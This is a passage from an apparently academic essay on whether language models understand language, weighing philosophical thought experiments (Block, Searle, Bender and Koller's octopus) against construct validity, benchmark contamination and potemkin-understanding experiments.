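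Shieber (2006), in *Does the Turing Test Demonstrate Intelligence or Not?*, calculates how soon a machine that relied only on memorised conversations would fail. He takes an estimate from physics that the universe can store at most about 10¹²⁰ bits, and generously raises it to 10²⁰⁰. English text carries about one bit per character, so there are roughly 2ⁿ likely texts of n characters. These texts outnumber the 10²⁰⁰ bits available to store them once n reaches about 670, which is some 140 words, or less than a minute of talk. Even a machine as large as the universe could not pass a longer test by memorisation alone.

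This argument holds only if testers choose their conversations at random from everything that someone might say. Like Dennett's argument for unrestricted questioning, it is much weaker for small talk, because a machine could store much of what people are likely to say. Block suggests that a modest store combined with tricks like ELIZA's might do as well as most people, who get bored and lose track of the conversation. The argument also fails for a published benchmark, because a table of a hundred answer letters is enough for a perfect score on a hundred items like the kettle one.

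A language model has far too few weights to be Block's machine, though it may well have memorised particular test items. Long and unpredictable questioning can therefore still provide evidence about real systems, but this limit on size does not answer Block's objection to the idea that replying sensibly is all there is to intelligence. Dennett proposed also requiring the machine to reply without a search that grows exponentially. Block answered that this gives up the behavioural definition, because it imposes a condition on what happens inside the machine. Shieber accepts that some such condition is necessary, and argues that the conversation itself can show whether a machine meets it.

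### Searle's room

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, the American philosopher John Searle (1980) argues more broadly that a person could carry out any program, whatever its design, and still lack the understanding it was supposed to produce. Searle imagines himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing, which he cannot read, and rules in English for matching the symbols by their shapes. He follows the rules and hands back symbols that Chinese speakers outside take for apt answers. He is doing everything a computer would do, yet he understands no Chinese, so he infers that running a program cannot be enough for understanding. He holds that a machine that did understand would need causal powers equal to those of the brain.

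According to the systems reply, the man is only one part of the system, and the understanding belongs to the whole, including the rules and the paper. In a letter quoted by a contributor to The New York Review of Books, Searle answered that the man together with bits of paper is no different from the man alone. The contributor objected that nobody had claimed the larger system gives the man himself any new power. The objection seems right, since a person can understand Chinese without any single neuron doing so. But it shows only that the man's ignorance doesn't settle what the system understands. Block also doesn't go as far as Searle. He thinks some systems of people shuffling symbols would be intelligent, if the causal relations among the systems' states mirrored those among our mental states.

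### The octopus

In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argue that language models cannot learn meaning, even in principle, if they are trained only on form, which is the text itself. They take meaning to be a relation between a text and what somebody wants to communicate with it. The text supplies one side of this relation, and they argue that nobody can learn a relation from one side only.

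In Bender and Koller's thought experiment, two people on separate islands send each other messages through an undersea cable. An octopus taps the cable and learns to predict the messages so well that it can take one person's place. But it has never seen a coconut, so it could not pick one out from a group of objects, however well it used the word "coconut" in messages.

Unlike Block and Searle, Bender and Koller think their imaginary learner would fail some tests. *Climbing towards NLU* predicts that a system trained only on form would fail a sufficiently sensitive test, because it could not connect its words to the world. They illustrate this by giving GPT-2, an early language model, a cry for help from someone in danger. Chatbots now often give sensible advice in such cases, so either the prediction was wrong or the test was not sensitive enough. No success could refute the prediction unless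 somebody specifies in advance what a sufficiently sensitive test would be.

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, reply from cognitive science that meaning does not depend on reference in this way. They note that "justice" and "wit" have no object anyone could point to, and that people understand "aphid-sized accordion" although no such thing exists. Even for a concrete term like "postage stamp", we can imagine stamps made of glass or larger than a house. They conclude that the term's meaning comes mainly from its relations to other concepts, such as payment, letters and delivery. Philosophers call these relations its conceptual role. In physics, for instance, f = ma relates force, mass and acceleration to one another rather than defining each separately.

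Piantadosi and Hill argue that a model can learn such relations from text because people's concepts shaped the text, just as astronomers can infer a theory of gravity from the moon's movements. They cite research showing that a model trained only on text can recover much of the geometry of colour, including which colours resemble one another. Other researchers have matched separately trained representations of two languages well enough to translate between them, without being told which words correspond.

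They do not claim that such models have everything a person has. Reference is one part of a concept's role, and it matters for "coconut" but not for "wit", so they would say that the octopus has part of the meaning of "coconut". They compare the octopus to people who used the word "water" before anyone knew what water was made of. This is a good answer to the claim that form yields no meaning. But those people could still find water when they were thirsty, so they lacked much less than the octopus does.

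### Borrowing reference from other speakers

Another reply is that reference matters, but models can get it from other people. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, describe a version of this argument by Mandelkern and Linzen before rejecting it. In one example, Lucy reads on an unreliable web page that Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic, and repeats this to her teacher. Gödel proved it, and Lucy knows nothing else about Peano. She has still said something false about Peano, because she got the name from people who use it for him. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that the words in a model's training text also have a history of use, which determines what the model's words refer to. On their view, the octopus could refer to coconuts without having seen one.

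The community's role in fixing what words refer to answers the claim that words cannot refer without direct contact, but it does little to show that the speaker understands them. A speaker can refer to Peano while understanding almost nothing about him. The more the community contributes to what a word refers to, the less a tester can learn about a particular speaker from successful reference.

### Models trained on images and action

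Bender and Koller's premise does not cover every current system, since developers now train many leading models on images as well as text, and some to act through a computer or a robot. A model that can pick out the coconut in a photograph of several objects can do something the octopus could not. Piantadosi and Hill noted in 2022 that models trained on both images and text matched human judgements better than those trained on text alone. They added that even these models could not simulate how their own behaviour would affect their surroundings, and did not know the goals that lead people to use words.

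The numbers in a digital photograph of a kettle depend on the kettle that stood in front of the camera, in a way that the letters of "kettle" do not. This is a reply to critics who may object that a photograph is only an array of numbers, and so more form. Training on action adds another connection to the world, because a robot that brings a saucepan when someone asked for the kettle can detect the mistake and try again.

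This weakens the claim that models have no connection with coconuts and kettles. It does less to show that models grasp meaning in Bender and Koller's sense, which concerns what speakers want to communicate. A photograph of a kettle does not show that the host is offering tea, although a film of her filling two cups for a guest might.

*A Machine Incarnation of an Old Philosophical Problem* (1991) proposed a Total Turing Test, which a machine passes only if it can do everything a person can do with objects as well as with words. According to its abstract, such a test escapes Searle's argument because a machine that passed could pick out the things its symbols refer to. But the paper adds that no test of this kind can guarantee a mind, and that we could explain the machine's success without supposing it had one.

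### Whether the output means anything

Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that a language model's outputs have no literal meaning. They reason that an output needs certain intentions behind it to have a literal meaning, and that language models cannot have such intentions.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye support the first premise with ambiguous words. Sita mistakes a cricket bat stuck in a window for the animal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see the cricket bat and naturally takes her to mean that. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that what she said was false. If so, her intention determined what "bat" meant, rather than the most natural interpretation. They extend this to all words. The same marks on paper could belong to any number of possible languages, so something has to connect a speaker's words with one set of conventions. If a speaker says that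 there is something in the boot, her intention determines whether she is speaking British English, in which a boot may be part of a car, or Canadian English.

These intentions need not be explicit. A child can mean something by a word without having the concept of a convention, because her thought about a bat explains why she says "bat". Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that nothing inside a language model explains its output in this way. The program cuts text into tokens, chosen for efficiency rather than meaning, and gives each one a number. They say that "bat" gets the same vector, or list of numbers, whether it refers to an animal or to sports equipment. They add that the network, whose design also works for proteins or brain scans, cannot detect that its numbers stand for words. It is trained only to predict tokens.

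The second premise is weaker than the first. The claim about "bat" is true of the network's initial vector, but later layers adjust each vector according to the surrounding tokens, so "bat" comes to have different vectors in a sentence about caves and a sentence about cricket. This removes one reason for thinking that the network cannot distinguish the two meanings, though it does not amount to an intention. Piantadosi and Hill go further, arguing that a model's output comes from structured internal states with conceptual roles, so the model intends the corresponding meanings. They also think that large models probably do some implicit planning about what to output. Researchers could help to settle this by inspecting a network, but not by learning how it was trained.

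Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer the appeal to deference with an example from Saul Kripke. A man who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to his pet aardvark is not referring to the emperor. To borrow the name's reference, he has to intend to use it as the person he heard it from did. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that this intention must be very slight, no more than an intention to belong to a linguistic community, and that nobody has shown that models lack it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye respond that such a general intention could not settle which sense of "bat" a speaker meant. They object similarly to Cappelen and Dever's proposal that a name refers to the main causal source of the information a system associates with it. If the main source for "Muhammad" is a famous boxer, a bank's chatbot would refer to the boxer whenever it told a customer called Muhammad his credit score.

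Hattiangadi and Schoubye test the appeal to conceptual role on the word "and", where it looks strongest. According to this theory, someone means *and* by a word if she infers "A and B" from A together with B, and infers each of A and B from "A and B". Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that an electronic circuit can have the same structure, with high and low voltages in place of true and false. They argue that the structure amounts to the concept *and* only if A and B stand for something that can be true or false, and that a model's outputs do not. This step relies on their earlier claim that models lack the required attitudes, so anyone who rejects that claim need not accept their answer about "and".

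Hattiangadi and Schoubye also argue that meaning makes no difference to a language model. They imagine a community that speaks English*, a language with the grammar of English but very different meanings. If its members wrote exactly the same texts as English speakers, a model trained on those texts would end up with the same weights as one trained on English. But people write about what happens to them, so if "kettle" meant *umbrella*, the word would soon appear in different sentences. Even if the texts were identical, Mandelkern and Linzen could say that the two models' words referred to different things because the words had different histories.

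Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that chatbots are useful. If an ant's trail in the sand happened to spell a sentence about a bat, a passer-by would read it as English while knowing that the ant had said nothing. They think users treat a chatbot's output in the same way, and often learn something true by pretending that a competent speaker wrote it. On this view, the letter C in the kettle test is never an answer, however many items the chatbot gets right. Whether the chatbot understands the question is partly a separate matter, since a person who cannot speak or write may still understand what other people say.

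### Chatbot Z

In *Do Zombies Understand?*, Goldstein and Stanovsky (2024) ask whether understanding requires consciousness, which they define as subjective experience. They describe a chatbot called Z, which runs on ordinary hardware and performs only mathematical operations. Anyone can inspect its code, training data and weights. Z excels on every existing benchmark and will excel on any future test, but it seems to experience nothing. It is the chatbot version of a philosophical zombie, an imaginary being that is physically identical to a person and behaves like one but has no experiences.

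Goldstein and Stanovsky offer two definitions of understanding. A model has *functional understanding* of a task if it performs at least as well as a human expert. It has *conscious understanding* if it also has subjective experience. Z therefore understands under the first definition but not the second. They do not say which definition is correct, but they think that people who argue about language models often use different definitions without noticing. They also observe that researchers have repeatedly treated a task as a sign of understanding, then moved to a harder one when machines mastered it, as with chess and then Go.

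The argument against behavioural tests assumes that understanding requires conscious experience, and that a system could pass every test without having any. People who accept the first assumption may doubt the second. If consciousness is needed to produce the behaviour that the tests measure, then no system could pass every test without it, and passing enough tests would be evidence of consciousness.

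The first assumption is also questionable. A sleeping woman still understands French, although she may be experiencing nothing, so understanding a language can't consist in having an experience at the time. A defender can reply that she is the kind of being that has experiences. This is more plausible, but the defender must then explain what the capacity for experience contributes to her understanding of French, as distinct from her enjoyment of it.

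Goldstein and Stanovsky consider the objection that what matters is how Z works, not whether it is conscious. Z might, for instance, be a lookup table. They reply that language allows infinitely many texts and Z's memory is finite, so a table would eventually fail. This does not rule out a table in a test with a time limit because, as Block pointed out, the number of conversations that fit into an hour is finite. If there is no time limit, people fail too, since nobody could keep up a conversation for five hundred years. Shieber's estimate of the universe's capacity is a better reason for ruling out the table.

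They also claim that the question of consciousness underlies the whole debate about language models, which seems too strong. Block thinks his machine is unintelligent because its processing is too simple, and Bender and Koller deny that their octopus understands language even though it may have a rich inner life.

### Weak evidence and no evidence

In a later paper, Shieber distinguishes several ways in which passing a test might support a conclusion. If a pass were deductive proof of intelligence, nothing unintelligent could pass, and Block's machine shows that no test meets this standard. But a pass may still be evidence of intelligence because intelligence is the best explanation of it. The philosopher James Moor defended such a view in the 1970s, and his critic Stalker replied that "the machine is following a certain program" explains the pass better. This kind of evidence can be stronger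 or weaker, depending on which rival explanations testers have ruled out.

Block's argument and the octopus thought experiment both allow behaviour to count as evidence of understanding. A tester who suspects that a chatbot has memorised the answers can write new questions. If she suspects that it has only learnt which words go together, she can show it photographs, or ask it to guide someone through a repair and see whether the repair works. Good results would make these explanations less likely, though they would not prove that the chatbot understands.

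If Searle's argument is right, or if understanding requires consciousness, a system could pass every behavioural test without understanding, so better questions would not settle the matter. Goldstein and Stanovsky suggest that anyone who thinks understanding requires consciousness should look instead to research on brain activity during conscious experience.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye's position is less clear-cut. They hold that an apt output is meaningful only if the right attitudes produced it. But they also say that implicit attitudes show in behaviour, so a chatbot's behaviour, along with facts about how its network works, should be some evidence of whether it has them.

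People who think understanding requires consciousness can still learn something from a failed test. Conscious understanding, as Goldstein and Stanovsky define it, includes functional understanding, so a chatbot that keeps mistaking "The kettle's on" for a warning about the kitchen lacks both. It is therefore consistent for them to cite a chatbot's failures as evidence that it doesn't understand while refusing to count its successes as proof that it does.

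## The view that a validated test supports a limited claim

Professional test designers hold that a score supports a claim about a property only as far as someone has given good reasons to think the test measures that property. Suppose a developer shows that scores on a hundred items like the kettle one correlate with success at recognising indirect offers in ordinary conversation, and do not depend on vocabulary or the length of the options. A score of 91 is then evidence about a chatbot's ability to recognise indirect offers, but not yet about its grasp of irony. The developer can make this limited claim without settling whether the chatbot "really" understands the offers.

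### Construct validity

In the early 1950s a committee of the American Psychological Association tried to decide what researchers should find out about a test before anyone publishes it. Its main innovation was the idea of construct validity, which two of its members, Cronbach and Meehl, explained in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955), a paper that testers still cite.

Some tests need little theory. An employer can have applicants manipulate blocks, see later who does well in the job, and calculate the correlation between test scores and job performance, a number from −1 to 1 that measures how closely the two rise and fall together. If the correlation is high, the test is useful, whatever it measures. A teacher who wants to know whether pupils can spell the words on a list can test them on a fair sample of those words. Neither method works for anxiety, because no single outside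 measure counts as anxiety itself and nobody can list every anxious act. Cronbach and Meehl call such a property a construct, an attribute that psychologists postulate and expect test performance to reflect. If tests can measure understanding, it is presumably a construct too.

Their example is an imaginary test, X, whose scores correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when someone tells them they have failed a psychology examination. The claim that X scores are related to this sweating needs no further defence. But if a psychologist claims that X measures proneness to anxiety, a critic can suggest that it measures academic ambition, since ambitious students also sweat when they fail. The psychologist then needs other results. X correlates 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of how tense a student is and 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale, but hardly at all with social class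 or career aims. These results fit anxiety and make ambition an unlikely explanation.

Cronbach and Meehl call the system of expected connections around a construct a nomological network. Some of these connections link the construct to things anyone can observe, and others link it to other constructs. A researcher validates a test by deriving predictions from the network and checking them. When a prediction fails, she still has to find out whether the test or the theory is wrong.

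They warn against concluding simply that a test "is valid", because validity comes in degrees. Suppose psychologists define creativity as something independent of knowledge, and a supposed test of creativity correlates 0.40 with a test of arithmetical knowledge. The square of a correlation gives the proportion of variation two measures share, so at least 16% of the variation in the creativity scores is irrelevant to creativity. If the scores also correlate 0.60 with success at a practical puzzle that takes some creativity, 36% is a tentative lower bound on the relevant proportion. The test's validity then lies between 36% and 84%.

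A validation also persuades only people who accept the network. If one psychologist uses "aggressiveness" to mean open assault and another includes repressed hostility, the same evidence may convince the second that a test measures aggressiveness and the first that it does not. Accounts of understanding differ in a similar way. Chen and colleagues distinguish accounts that define it by a system's abilities from those that define it by inner representations, and either kind may add a requirement about history or experience. If a tester validates the kettle items as a measure of an ability, someone who thinks understanding requires conscious experience still has no reason to change their mind.

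### What reviewers found in language-model benchmarks

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, examined how well the makers of benchmarks do this work. They began with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing from 2018 to 2024. They narrowed these to 445 papers that each introduced a benchmark, using a keyword search, then a screening by a language model, then a screening by hand. 29 specialists then answered questions about what each benchmark was meant to measure, its tasks, its scoring and the claims its makers drew from it.

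Nearly every paper had at least one weakness. About 78% defined the property they set out to measure, but almost half of those definitions concerned terms whose meaning is disputed. Only 53% offered any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to. Just 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models, so readers of the others could not tell whether a small lead was due to chance. In 12% of cases, the makers took all their items from whatever data sets were easily available. Bean and colleagues illustrate the danger of this with a mathematics exam taken without calculators. The exam uses numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a good score does not predict how a model will do with larger numbers.

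The exact percentages are uncertain. For the 46 papers that two people reviewed, agreement between reviewers averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also omits benchmarks that companies release without peer review. But even after generous corrections, there would still be many papers that never argue for inferring the property from the score.

Bean and colleagues also examine one benchmark in detail: GSM8K, a collection of mathematics word problems for schoolchildren. Its makers described it as useful for probing informal reasoning. To solve a problem, a model must read it, work out the steps and do the arithmetic. The makers gave their own model a calculator to reduce the effect of arithmetic, but they did not separate reading from reasoning or analyse the mistakes. Bean and colleagues conclude that GSM8K is generally a valid measure of performance on such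 school problems. They are less satisfied with treating a high score as evidence of logical reasoning in general.

Another way to check benchmarks is to compare how they rank models. Benchmarks that measure the same property should produce more similar rankings than benchmarks that measure different properties. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and analysed 48 of them. Benchmarks labelled "reasoning" agreed with those labelled "knowledge" about as well as they agreed with one another. The labels may not pick out separate abilities, or one broad ability may drive most scores, which Desai and colleagues did not rule out.

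Among benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusing harmful requests, a shared question format also predicted similar rankings better than a shared subject did. For instance, a multiple-choice benchmark for refusal grouped with other multiple-choice benchmarks rather than with refusal benchmarks that let models answer freely. High scores on the kettle items might therefore partly reflect skill at multiple-choice questions. The developer could check by making the same offers in open conversation and seeing whether the same chatbots still score highest.

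The label "social bias benchmark" looks doubtful for one test, BBQ. One of its items says that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks which of them is strong. The correct answer is that nobody can tell. A model that assumes men are stronger will choose John, but so may a model that reasons badly. Desai and colleagues found that accuracy on BBQ correlated more closely with scores on the reasoning benchmarks than with scores on the other bias benchmarks.

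### How much a pass is worth

An invented example shows why a test can be good for people and poor for models. Imagine a test of whether someone understands indirect offers, and suppose that 90% of people who understand them pass and 5% of people who don't also pass. Before the test, the examiner thinks it equally likely that a candidate understands or doesn't. With even odds at the start, the probability that a candidate who passes understands is

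0.90 / (0.90 + 0.05) ≈ 0.95.

Now suppose that 95% of models that understand indirect offers pass, but so do 60% of models that don't. The same calculation gives

0.95 / (0.95 + 0.60) ≈ 0.61.

A pass raises the examiner's confidence that a person understands from 50% to 95%, but for a model it raises it only from 50% to 61%. Models that understand pass slightly more often than people who understand, so the weaker result for models is due entirely to the 60% pass rate among models that don't understand.

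Failing the test is still informative for both people and models. The probability that a person who fails understands is 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.95), or about 10%. For a model it is 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.40), or about 11%. Failing a test may therefore be good evidence that a model doesn't understand, even when passing it is only weak evidence that the model does.

The 60% is high because models can pass without understanding in ways that people seldom can. A person who doesn't grasp indirect offers can guess or cheat, but a model may have been trained on the test item and its answer, or on hundreds of similar items. Researchers call this contamination, and Bean and colleagues think it likely even when developers act in good faith. They add that a popular benchmark influences later models, because developers keep the methods that raise scores on it. When other researchers wrote new problems similar to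 those in GSM8K, models did markedly worse on them, which suggests that some of the original scores came from contamination.

Adding more items of the same kind may not help. If the two results were independent, a model that passed a second test with the same figures would reach about 71%. But a model that passed the first test because it had read similar items will probably pass the second for the same reason, and the examiner then learns almost nothing from the second result. She needs items that the training text does not help with. Bean and colleagues recommend keeping some items unpublished, generating fresh ones by program, and adding a distinctive "canary string" to published files so that people can trace them in training data.

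A test can still be valid for a model that has seen similar items. Cronbach and Meehl discuss an older version of this problem, coaching for intelligence tests. A rise in scores after coaching doesn't count against the test if pupils' schoolwork improves too, but if only the scores improve, the test is a poor measure of intellectual ability. Similarly, a model that has read thousands of scenes between hosts and guests may have learnt how offers work, roughly as people do, so the examiner has to find out whether it has improved at anything besides the test.

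The example also assumes that someone can sort candidates into those who understand and those who don't before calculating the percentages. For people, teachers who have talked with the candidates for a year can do this fairly well. Nobody has an agreed way to do it for models, so the 60% is much harder to estimate than the 5%. A tester might take a simple program that everybody agrees understands nothing, train it on leaked answers, and see how it scores. But she would learn about only one way of passing without understanding.

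### Why examinations work for people

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) explains why few people pass a good examination without understanding the subject. People misunderstand things in a limited number of ways, and examiners know most of them. Someone who thinks a haiku's lines have five, eight and five syllables, instead of five, seven and five, will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so one or two questions will reveal the mistake.

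They express this mathematically. Let X be the set of all strings of text relevant to a concept, such as possible definitions and possible examples. An interpretation of the concept is a function f that gives each string in X the value 1 if it counts as valid and 0 if it doesn't. There is one correct interpretation, f\*. The set Fₕ contains every interpretation that a person might have, including f\* and all the human misunderstandings. A *keystone set* S is a smallest set of strings such that

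if f is in Fₕ and f(x) = f\*(x) for every x in S, then f = f\*.

A person who answers every item in the keystone set correctly must have the correct interpretation, because no human misunderstanding is consistent with all those answers.

Suppose people misunderstand haikus in only two ways. Some think the syllable pattern is five, eight, five, and others accept any three-line poem. An examiner shows each candidate a poem with the pattern five, eight, five and asks whether it is a haiku. Both groups wrongly say yes, so that one poem is a keystone set for people. A machine might instead accept any three-line poem that mentions a season. If the examiner's poem mentions no season, the machine correctly rejects it and passes, even though it would still accept a poem about autumn with three lines of four syllables each.

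Let Fₗ be the set of interpretations that a language model might have. Human keystones are valid tests for models if Fₗ = Fₕ, or more generally if every interpretation in Fₗ is also in Fₕ. A model has *potemkin understanding* if it gets every item in a keystone set right but f ≠ f\*, and each string it then gets wrong is a potemkin. The name comes from Potemkin villages, which were façades with no houses behind them. Such a model can still be expected to do well on more questions from the same examination, since those resemble the ones it passed, but the examiner would be wrong to expect it to do well at everything else that a person with the same mark could do.

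Other evidence suggests that models respond to human tests in ways that people don't. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) reports that models' answers to personality questionnaires grouped mainly by whether agreeing with a statement raised or lowered the score, rather than by the traits the questionnaires were supposed to measure. Models agreed both that they were introverts and that they were extroverts. Schimmack, in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, complains that few psychologists follow Cronbach and Meehl's advice, so nobody knows how valid many popular measures are even for people.

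### Defining a concept and using it

To look for potemkins, Mancoridis and colleagues took a correct definition as the keystone. They assumed that a person who can clearly define a haiku understands what a haiku is. They chose 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques, such as the haiku and the slant rhyme, 9 concepts from game theory, such as the zero-sum game, and 11 psychological biases, such as the sunk cost fallacy. Each model had four tasks:

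- Define the concept. The researchers marked the 224 definitions themselves.
- Classify examples as true or false instances. Some of the literary examples came from poetry competitions held after the models' training data ended. Economics doctoral students wrote the examples for game theory, and psychologists labelled posts from an online forum for biases.
- Generate an example that meets extra conditions, such as a slant rhyme about friendship that includes a particular word.
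- Edit something so that it becomes, or stops being, an instance. For example, a model might have to fill a gap in a haiku.

The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. For each of the other tasks, the researchers calculated a potemkin rate, the proportion of questions a model got wrong about concepts it had defined correctly. Guessing gets half of the classification questions right, so they doubled the rate for that task to make 1 mean no better than chance. They did not double the other two rates.

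| Model | Classifying (doubled) | Generating | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3 | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0.36 |
| Claude-3.5 | 0.49 | 0.23 | 0.29 |
| GPT-4o | 0.53 | 0.38 | 0.35 |
| Gemini-2.0 | 0.54 | 0.41 | 0.43 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.47 | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Qwen2-VL | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.52 |
| Overall | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

In plain terms, the models misclassified a little over a quarter of the examples and failed about two in five of the generating and editing tasks. (The conference version of Mancoridis and colleagues' paper gives the overall classification rate as 0.44, but the rates for the seven models are the same in both versions and average about 0.55.) In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained that the first and third lines rhyme in an ABAB scheme, but when asked to complete a verse whose first line ended in "out", it ended the third with "soft". It then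 seemed to recognise that the two words do not rhyme.

All seven models came out in 2024 or early 2025, and developers have released several generations since. The table is evidence that models can define a concept and fail to use it, but poor evidence of how often a model from late 2026 does so. Anyone can run the published items on newer models, but a good result would be hard to interpret because those models may have been trained on the items.

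Some of the failures may also have had little to do with the concepts. To generate an example of Pareto optimality, an outcome in which nobody can do better without someone else doing worse, a model had to fill in a table of payoffs so that it had exactly the specified number of such outcomes, sometimes without repeating any number. Gemini-2.0 and Qwen2-VL failed every generating task in game theory, while Claude-3.5 passed every one on psychological biases. A student who understood Pareto optimality might still make a mistake on a task like that. Bean and colleagues found the same fault in many benchmarks, which require abilities they are not meant to measure.

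### Models that grade their own work

A model that misuses a concept might have a consistent but wrong idea of it, like the person who expects eight syllables in the middle line. To test this, Mancoridis and colleagues asked nine models, the seven above and OpenAI's o1-mini and o3-mini, to produce five true and five false examples of each concept. In separate queries, they asked each model whether each of its own examples was an instance of the concept. They again doubled the rate of disagreement, so a score of 1 means chance. The incoherence scores ranged from 0.03 for o3-mini to 0.64 for GPT-4o, with 0.22 overall. GPT-4o's judgements therefore contradicted its earlier answers about a third of the time, which a consistent misunderstanding would not explain. But o3-mini's hardly ever did, so even then the problem was not common to all language models.

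The researchers extended this into an automatic procedure that needs no human markers. It starts with a question from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark that covers many subjects. If the model answers correctly, it writes five related questions and answers them, then produces a version of each answer that contains a subtle mistake. The same model grades the answers, and the researchers count how often the grade is wrong and double that rate. The doubled rate was 0.62 overall, so about 31% of the grades were wrong. Claude-3.5 had the lowest doubled rate, 0.36, and Gemini-2.0 the highest, 0.86.

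Mancoridis and colleagues call this a lower bound on the true rate. If the model rejects its own answer, it misunderstood the concept either when answering, if the answer was wrong, or when grading, if the answer was correct. If it accepts a wrong answer, the procedure misses the error, so the true rate can only be higher. In one of their examples, Claude wrote a question about two people, one whose father's grandfather was the brother of the other's mother's grandfather. It correctly answered that they were third cousins but did not agree with this answer when grading, so the mistake was in the grading.

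The argument works only if every disagreement shows a misunderstanding, which is doubtful. A tired teacher can mark a correct answer wrong and still understand what cousins are. The model was also told to accept an answer only if the reasoning was completely correct, so it may have rejected right answers for small flaws in the explanation. The 31% is therefore better read as a rate of inconsistency than as a minimum amount of misunderstanding.

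### Whether people would do better

A post on the forum LessWrong, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, criticises the choice of keystone because students can pass examinations by memorising definitions they cannot apply, and some people can give good examples of a concept they could not define. The post also objects that doubling the rates makes them look worse, but it overcorrects by halving all three columns of the table, when the researchers had doubled only the classification rates.

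The objection about students is more serious. Mancoridis and colleagues did not give the same tasks to people. They selected mistakes that they thought no person who understood the concept would make, and some examples, such as rhyming "out" with "soft", are convincing. But if economics students who can define a Nash equilibrium failed a third of the generating tasks, a correct definition would not be a keystone even for people, and the models' failures on those tasks would not be potemkins by the paper's own definition. The researchers partly answer this objection by simulating stricter keystones, which required several correct classifications as well as a correct definition. The models' success on ten further questions rose only modestly.

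Even the critical post's author accepts that the results are some evidence that models generalise badly, and guesses that people would fail less often. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives a milder reading of the potemkin result alongside other findings, describing models' understanding in use as "real but uneven" and tied to the statistics of their training data. Both readings are compatible with the table. The experiment best supports a narrow conclusion about testing: a correct definition from one of these models was a poor guide to whether it could use the concept.

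### Criteria and correlates

A follower of Wittgenstein will object to treating understanding as a construct. In Cronbach and Meehl's network, laws that researchers discover and may revise connect a construct with observable behaviour. People first judged heat by touch, for example, but later came to trust thermometers more. Similarly, psychologists first valued Binet's intelligence test because it agreed with teachers' judgements. By 1955, if three teachers called a child with an IQ of 135 stupid, psychologists would ask what had distorted the teachers' judgement. It is hard to imagine a test of understanding gaining this authority over ordinary judgement. If a test indicated that a pupil understood the "+2" series, but he could not continue it in any circumstances, people would reject the test. This is because continuing the series is a criterion of understanding it, a ground for saying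 that he understands which comes from the meaning of the word rather than from a correlation that researchers discovered.

Cronbach and Meehl would answer that a construct gets its meaning from the whole network, so psychologists will know exactly what anxiety is only when they know all the laws that involve it. Chihara and Fodor gave much the same answer about words for mental states. This answer is less convincing for "understands" than for a technical term, because teachers use the word competently without knowing any such laws. Testers also depend on this competence. In the invented example, the 90% and 5% figures were meaningful only because teachers had already sorted the candidates.

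*Asymmetric Communication* (2026) takes a stricter view, based on Wittgenstein's idea of a language game, an activity that includes using words. It places meaning and accountability entirely on the human side of a conversation with a language model, because of what taking part in a language game requires and not because of any present limit of the technology. If that is right, no validation could make a model's score evidence of understanding. But the remarks about criteria do not show that taking part requires something no machine could have, and the argument depends on this.

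The objection also leaves open which questions a tester should ask. Sahlgren and Carlsson (2021), in *The Singleton Fallacy*, point out that people recognise several kinds of understanding even for a word like "door". Someone may use it correctly in sentences, point to a door, or get up and open one. If a man carrying something heavy calls out "Door!" and a bystander replies "Yes, it is", the bystander knows the word but has missed the request. A model trained only on text may have the first of these abilities without the others. To validate her test, the tester therefore has to decide which ability her claim is about, choose a fair sample of occasions, and check that nothing else would produce the same results. She has to do this even if every item she chooses is a criterion in Wittgenstein's sense.

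Wittgenstein observed that a formula may occur to someone who cannot use it. This is a reason to distrust definitions as a test of understanding, in people as well as in models. A tester who took this seriously would ask a model to write haikus before asking it what a haiku is. If she asked only for definitions, she could claim only that the model defines haikus correctly.

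## Whether success survives a change of wording or situation

Writing good haikus is a better test of understanding than defining them, but an examiner still sees only a few of the model's haikus. The claim that a model understands something implies that it would also succeed in cases nobody has tested. Wittgenstein described a pupil who was taught to add 2 and passed every test up to 1000, but then continued with 1004 and 1008. To test more of these cases, researchers often change a word, a fact in a story or the rule of a puzzle, and check whether the model's answer changes when it should.

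### Pronouns that depend on one word

Dennett took his sentence about the demonstrators' permit from a 1972 thesis by Terry Winograd. Winograd paired it with a version that has "feared violence" in place of "advocated violence", so that "they" refers to the councillors instead of the demonstrators. In 2011 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed a test made up of such pairs, the Winograd Schema Challenge. In his best-known pair, a trophy doesn't fit in a suitcase because "it" is too large or too small. "It" refers to the trophy in the first version and the suitcase in the second.

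Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022), in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, explain why the challenge seemed to require understanding. The tester shows a system one sentence from each pair, chosen at random. A system that relies on a clue both sentences share, such as which noun is nearer, will be right about one and wrong about the other, so it will score 50% on average, no better than guessing. Levesque also excluded pairs in which one noun is associated with the changed word, as "racecar" is with "fast". The designers thought that a system could then do well only if it knew, for instance, why councils refuse permits.

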